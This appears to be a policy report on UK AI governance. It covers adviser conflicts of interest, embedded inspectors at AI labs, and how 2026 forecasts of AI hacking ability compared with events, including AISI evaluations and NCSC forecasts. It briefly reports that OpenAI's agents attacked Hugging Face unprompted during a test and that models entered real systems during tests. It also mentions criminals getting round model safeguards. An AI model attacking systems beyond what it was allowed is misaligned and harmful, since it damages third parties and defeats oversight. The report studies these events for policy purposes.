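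Clifford was the third person close to Sunak's AI policy to go to Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, took a job in its external affairs team in 2025, and Sunak became a paid senior adviser later that year. Both first had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed jobs that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak weighed his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company, and ACOBA did the same for Booth-Smith. ACOBA's advice normally included a two-year ban on lobbying the government after leaving office, but the committee couldn't punish anyone who ignored its advice. In July 2025 the government announced that it would close ACOBA and strengthen enforcement of the rules (McFadden, *Letter from Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster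 on Propriety and ethics*, 2025).

None of these moves proves that anyone favoured Anthropic while in government. Sunak's government set up the institute that tests Anthropic's models, which seems unlikely to have been a favour to the company, although Anthropic has generally welcomed such testing. It is equally hard to tell whether Klynge favoured Microsoft before leaving the Danish embassy to work there.

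### Which safeguards work for AI

| Safeguard | Clifford, as the prime minister's adviser | Army executives |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public, with gaps | Confidential |
| Recusal | Matters in which he had a financial interest, and all public purchasing | Matters affecting their financial interests; lawyers check every task |
| Divestment | One company, Faculty | None announced |
| Limits after leaving | 10 weeks, mainly on investments by his own firm | None announced |

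Disclosure lets outsiders look for bias only if it is public, but this puts off some candidates because investors' business partners may not want their affairs published. A government could compromise by publishing the names of companies but not the size of each stake.

Recusal works well for narrow decisions but badly for strategy. An adviser with shares in a data-centre company can leave the room when officials choose a data-centre contractor, but a recommendation to double public spending on computing affects almost every AI company. The adviser then either takes part despite the conflict or, as with Sankar, stays away from the subject entirely.

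Divestment removes the financial interest, so it suits full-time posts that involve broad decisions. Selling shares that have risen a lot can bring a large capital gains tax bill, so the US government lets officials postpone the tax when they must sell to take a job. Divestment can't help much when shares in a private start-up have no ready buyer, and it doesn't end friendships with former colleagues.

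Waiting periods can apply when people join government as well as when they leave. For a year, US officials must normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer unless their agency gives permission. Someone hired from OpenAI to test models might therefore have to avoid OpenAI's models during the year when they know most about them. An agency could reasonably let them help design and interpret the tests but leave the final judgment to a colleague.

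Clifford's 10-week limit after leaving ended in early October 2025. That may be long enough for gossip about an unreleased model to lose its value, but government plans for data centres or copyright law take years to carry out. The conditions DSIT published also set no waiting period before he could join an AI company. They only required him to discuss any confidential information when he left. A waiting period of six months to a year would be a reasonable minimum for someone who advises a prime minister on AI, and the government would probably have to pay the adviser for part of that time.

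### Putting public experts inside the companies

Governments could also place their own people inside AI companies. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told MPs that the independent experts who check AI developers could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that Byrne published. The Prime Minister's Office kept the principle of independent checks in its written summary but left out embedding. The government has not published a plan for it.

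The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant normally has at least two, who are public employees with offices on the site. The operator must give them the same immediate access as its own staff, and its employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, usually to seven years, so that none becomes too close to the people there.

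An equivalent inspector at an AI company could read its training plans, watch safety tests and see internal incident reports. This might improve foresight more than any other arrangement, because the inspector would see a model's abilities while the company was still training it. An inspector with a legal right to report to ministers would also avoid the confidentiality problem that former employees have.

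Placing four inspectors at each of five companies, at £200,000 a person including overheads, would cost £4 million a year. That is about 6% of the AI Security Institute's budget, so money is a minor obstacle compared with the lack of legal power. A nuclear operator needs a licence, so it can't refuse an inspector and stay in business. Britain has no such power over AI developers, most of which are American. It could start with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the White House would have to at least tolerate British inspectors at OpenAI or Anthropic, and it recently asked both companies to hold back models from British testers.

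Resident inspectors can also miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Less than a centimetre of metal lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC had inspectors at the plant throughout, and had let the operator postpone a shutdown for inspection. An AI company changes much faster than a power station, so an inspector there could miss even more and would need engineers elsewhere to check the most important findings.

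Seven years would also be far too long at an AI company, given the risk of cultural capture. One or two years would be safer, though an inspector might need the first few months to learn how the company works. The company would most like to hire the people who could learn this fastest, so inspectors' contracts would also need a waiting period before they could work there, with enough pay during that period that good engineers still applied.

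## The 2026 rise in AI hacking ability: who warned governments, and when

An inspector inside Anthropic in early 2026 would have seen a jump in AI hacking ability coming before almost anyone in government. That April, the company released Claude Mythos Preview to only a limited group of organisations because it was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. People advising governments through several channels had been tracking AI hacking for two years by then, so the expectations from each channel can be compared against the same events.

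| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a two-year forecast |
| May 2025 | The NCSC publishes a second forecast, up to 2027 |
| November 2025 | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that AI hacking ability doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | AISI cuts its estimate to 4.7 months but does not yet publish it |
| Late March 2026 | News of Mythos leaks, and Anthropic warns US officials |
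| Early April 2026 | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos |
| May 2026 | AISI publishes the 4.7-month estimate |
| June 2026 | The cyber security agencies of five allied countries warn of a change within months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 3 November 2026 | The NCSC warns of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months |
| 24 November 2026 | The NCSC reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September |
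| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest test network |

### The NCSC's two forecasts

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its forecasts draw on secret intelligence and on industry and academic knowledge. Its analysts use a fixed scale in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%. Few of the other channels have published advice so easy to check against later events.

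The first forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024. The analysts were almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. They expected it to help mainly with deceiving people and sorting stolen data, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. They expected writing malicious software and finding unknown flaws to still depend on human experts, so they judged it highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would benefit from any limited help AI gave with these tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their summary table, which gives novices a moderate gain in malicious software, from a low base, and organised criminal groups a minimal one.

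The analysts also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as human-level general intelligence, and advised readers to keep the assumption under review. In late 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and AI hacking ability started to grow faster. Those models would not have met the NCSC's definition of transformative AI, so a reader watching for that breakthrough would have seen no reason to revise the forecast.

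NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, looked further ahead. The analysts now thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. They were almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI and a large number that did not. But they thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to stay involved. They also warned that "Technical surprise is likely", which was honest but didn't help a minister tell which of the other judgments to doubt.

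### What the testers measured

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. AISI gives models a set of self-contained tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

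In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the rate in December and reported that success on tasks for people new to the profession had risen from about 10% to 50% in under two years. In February 2026 the institute re-estimated the doubling time for the period since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

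Other groups found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks in general implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used ten professional security experts to estimate the doubling time for hacking. It found 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, The Decoder reported.

AISI published the 4.7-month figure only in May, after Mythos had exceeded that growth rate. A bank that relied on public figures in April was using a rate AISI had replaced two months earlier. The NCSC may have had the new figure before May, since it works with AISI, but neither organisation has said when AISI shared it.

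### Extending the trend when the rate changes

Once somebody notices a change in the doubling rate, it is easy to include in a forecast, because the doublings before and after the change can be added together. If an ability doubles every *a* months for the first *s* months and every *b* months after that, it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*s/a* + (*t − s*)/*b*). An official in November 2025 who wanted to predict what length of task a model would manage in a year, starting from one hour, would set *t* to 12 and multiply one hour by this factor.

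| What happens in the 12 months | Doublings | Task length after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months throughout | 1.5 | 2.8 hours |
| Every 8 months for 3 months, then every 4.7 | 0.375 + 1.915 = 2.29 | 4.9 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months throughout | 2.55 | 5.9 hours |
| Doubling every 8 months, plus one sudden fourfold jump | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 11.3 hours |

The third row is closest to what the institute believed by February. It had found that growth had been faster since late 2024, so the November estimate had been too slow for about a year. It had not found that growth sped up that winter. Over the 14 months to February 2026, an ability that doubles every 8 months grows 3.4-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 7.9-fold. Testing the latest model corrects an error in the estimate of current ability but not in the estimated growth rate, which planners need to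 look ahead.

Mythos performed better than even the faster rate predicted. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, six months of growth gives 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. Sonnet was not the best hacking model of its time, but starting from twice its level still gives only 78 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos completed all six of the institute's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

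The institute's tests could barely measure an ability that high. Its longest task took 12 hours, and it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a task length. It had described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and in May it said it did not know whether Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a one-off break or a new trend.

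### How officials learned of Mythos

The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model through an accidental leak, which Claw Times, a small news site, dates to 26 March 2026. According to the site, Axios reported three days later that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" that year.

About a week before the limited release, Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An Anthropic co-founder later confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the company briefed senior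 officials across the government on the model's full capabilities. None of these reports gives the date of the first briefing, so the government may have had several weeks' notice or only a few days'.

British officials had their own evidence, because AISI tested Mythos before its release. The institute has not said when it received the model or when it told ministers. Around the end of March, it announced a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders could use frontier models (AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*). The timing may mean both knew Mythos was coming, but the institute had also just published research on AI agents' rapid progress in realistic attacks, which was enough reason to write the article.

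The British tests mattered because Anthropic's claims were hard for outsiders to check. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial, praised Anthropic for withholding the model from the public and briefing the government. A sceptic could reply that calling a product too dangerous to sell is also very good advertising. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, but the results show that the jump in ability was real and that Anthropic wasn't the only company to make it.

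The newer version of Mythos also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Officials who ask for a briefing only when a company announces a new model would miss an improvement like this.

Industry framing was more visible in the proposed remedies than in the warnings. According to the Miami Herald, US officials urged private organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos model to improve their security. This was sensible advice because the model could find flaws before attackers did, but it also made Anthropic's product part of the government's response to a danger that Anthropic had described. The NCSC mostly recommended measures that did not require AI, such as installing security updates promptly.

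### Two months without access

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American banks and power plants defend themselves. On 21 April, two weeks after the limited release, Axios reported that CISA had no access to Mythos, although some other government agencies were already using it. The Treasury was also trying to get access, and federal technology and security chiefs received a message that they should expect more information "in the coming weeks".

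Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Members of a House committee were briefed separately in mid-May. CISA was finally getting access to the model in June, but there was still no clear guidance on how to use it. Federal technology leaders had complained privately that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model to look for flaws, Defense One (2026) reported.

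The warning reached the top of the US government before the release, but the agency best placed to act on it waited about two months for access to the model. In the meantime, it could still have told companies to install updates faster, which doesn't require access, but it couldn't use the model to search for flaws.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treated the time open-weight models take to catch up as preparation time for defenders, because users can remove such models' safeguards. If an open model matched Mythos after four to seven months, the two-month delay would have used up roughly 29% to 50% of that time. AISI cautioned, however, that its measurements didn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos had made.

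The British government also tried frontier models on its own networks. A trial planned for four weeks grew into a larger project that found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. Other decisions took much longer. In 2025 the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that people already knew how to build secure products but lacked commercial reasons to do so. The government did not announce until its November 2026 Budget that it would consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

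### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, not years (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). Three months later, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In the same article, Dave Chismon of the NCSC predicted that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow, because automated defences were less mature than automated attacks.

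In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The number of nationally significant incidents has not risen steadily, since the previous two annual reviews counted 89 and then 204. These figures depend partly on how staff classify incidents, and they don't separate attacks that used AI.

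Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, launched the review on 3 November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

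The rise had therefore begun about two months before Horne warned that one might be coming. The delay may not have been due to carelessness, since victims can take weeks to discover an attack and longer to work out which tools the attacker used. But anyone who took the speech literally would have thought there was still time to prepare. Chismon's warning, published on 21 September, came closer to the start of the rise.

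The annual count ended on 31 August, so it can't show how large the rise was, and the NCSC's later announcement gave no number. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quoted the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These tools gave a typical attacker no new ability, but they were fast, thorough and cheap.

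The drop in cost may explain more of what happened in the autumn than the jump in ability that came with Mythos. In AISI's July tests, each attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model got less far in the test network, but that matters little to an attacker looking for the most poorly defended of a thousand companies.

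### Scoring the forecasts

| Published | Forecast | NCSC's word | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Probably right, but no count separates AI's share |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Right, as far as is publicly known |
| January 2024 | Any help with malicious software goes only to capable attackers | Highly likely | Doubtful |
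| May 2025 | The main advance is in finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely | Right, 11 months before Mythos |
| May 2025 | AI strengthens existing kinds of attack instead of creating new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
| May 2025 | A divide opens between systems that keep pace and those that don't | Almost certain | Right |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Came sooner, at least in tests |
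| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Too early to judge |

The third forecast is doubtful because Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with few technical skills had used its model to produce and sell ransomware. That is only one case, and the evidence comes from the company.

The NCSC's clearest miss is its forecast about automation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them. That summer models from several companies also got into real systems during tests, but mostly by basic means, so these attacks arguably weren't advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides better evidence against the forecast. It reports that, without human help, the two OpenAI models broke into a test network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in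 every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and breaking into a test network is not the same as attacking a working company. Still, the ability arrived within the period in which the NCSC had called it unlikely.

The Brier score, the measure of forecasting error introduced for the UK's AI scenarios, shows the size of this miss. Using the middle of each probability range, we get a score of 0.045 for a correct "highly likely" and 0.98 for a wrong "unlikely". The four forecasts from May 2025 that can be judged average about 0.27, which is better than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. More than nine-tenths of the error comes from the forecast about automation. If a more lenient judge decided that fully automated advanced attacks had not yet arrived, the average would be about 0.07.

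Some of what people feared in spring hasn't happened. Mythos caused alarm because it could find flaws nobody knew about, but the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks describes known weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

### Measured trend or expert judgment?

AISI's measurements gave the better warning about AI's hacking ability. The institute nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months when new results came in. The NCSC published its third full assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), 18 months after its second, though it issued other warnings in between. An ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 14-fold in that time.

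The NCSC's analysts were better at predicting what attackers would do. In May 2025 they wrote that criminals were highly likely to focus on getting round the safeguards on available models and commercial security-testing tools, and then offer the results as a service. The agency described something close to this in November 2026. Charts of task lengths could not have shown it, because the test tasks don't cover how criminals decide to spend their money. The tests also couldn't show how many organisations had left old flaws unfixed.

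Fitted curves and expert forecasts both had trouble predicting the jump. An exponential curve fitted to past models can only continue their average rate of improvement, and experts tend to expect the next two years to bring the same kind of change as the last two, on a larger scale. Anthropic could be specific about Mythos because it had already built the model, but its warning came only days or weeks before the release. The NCSC had identified the right ability 11 months earlier but had not said when it would make a large difference.

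The other channels contributed little in public. The International AI Safety Report had given no date for autonomous attacks. Trump had appointed the first members of his science council only about two weeks before the limited release, and the EU's scientific panel had no members yet.

The NCSC's newer forecasts run to 2028. In June 2026 it thought attackers would likely use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. By November something very like this had begun. The agency now considers it highly likely, meaning an 80–90% chance, that someone will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports this estimate less precisely, with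 "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary.

On 1 December, the day AISI's results on the two OpenAI models came out, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. NCSC's own May 2025 forecast was nearly 19 months old by then.

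### Why the cryptography review was quick

The day before, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month. The panel concluded that the attack did not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two lattice standards NIST issued in 2024. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

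The papers came with proofs that a computer had checked in the Lean language, so reviewers could concentrate on what the results meant for systems in use. Without such proofs, they might have spent days looking for a mistake. When the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum attack on a central lattice problem in April 2024, other researchers took eight days to find an error that invalidated it.

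The reviewers also had a narrow question to answer, whether the attack threatened particular standards with published designs. The main result was a quantum algorithm with a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, an attack that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps needs 2^64 steps when *n* = 256, while an exponential attack that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2^256. A result like this can be very important in theory without breaking a particular system, because the computation an attack needs in practice depends on the exact problem and its size. Specialists can work that out from the papers.

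NIST had also spent years preparing for such questions. In 2016 it began a public competition for new cryptographic standards and invited researchers everywhere to attack the candidates. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the candidates with an ordinary computer. By 2026 many people outside Anthropic understood the subject well and could study it without the company's permission.

The review probably took longer than the dates suggest. Anthropic published on the last day of November and the panel's assessment is also dated November, so the panel had almost certainly seen the work in advance. That would be sensible, because the warning and the expert opinion then arrived together. With Mythos, most of the people who had to respond got the warning first and could check it only weeks later, if at all.

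Hacking ability is much harder to review in this way than a proof, which stays the same whoever reads it. A model's success at hacking depends on its safeguards, how much computing the attacker can afford and how well the target is protected. AISI can measure some of this in a test network, but no committee could have proved in April how many hospitals would be attacked by Christmas.

Cryptography doesn't always get an open review either. That same week, US officials urged a faster move to new encryption because of unpublished discoveries about systems now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the NCSC had confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers. Independent cryptographers had nothing to examine this time, so other governments and companies had to trust the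 officials about both the need to move faster and the lack of an immediate, widespread threat.
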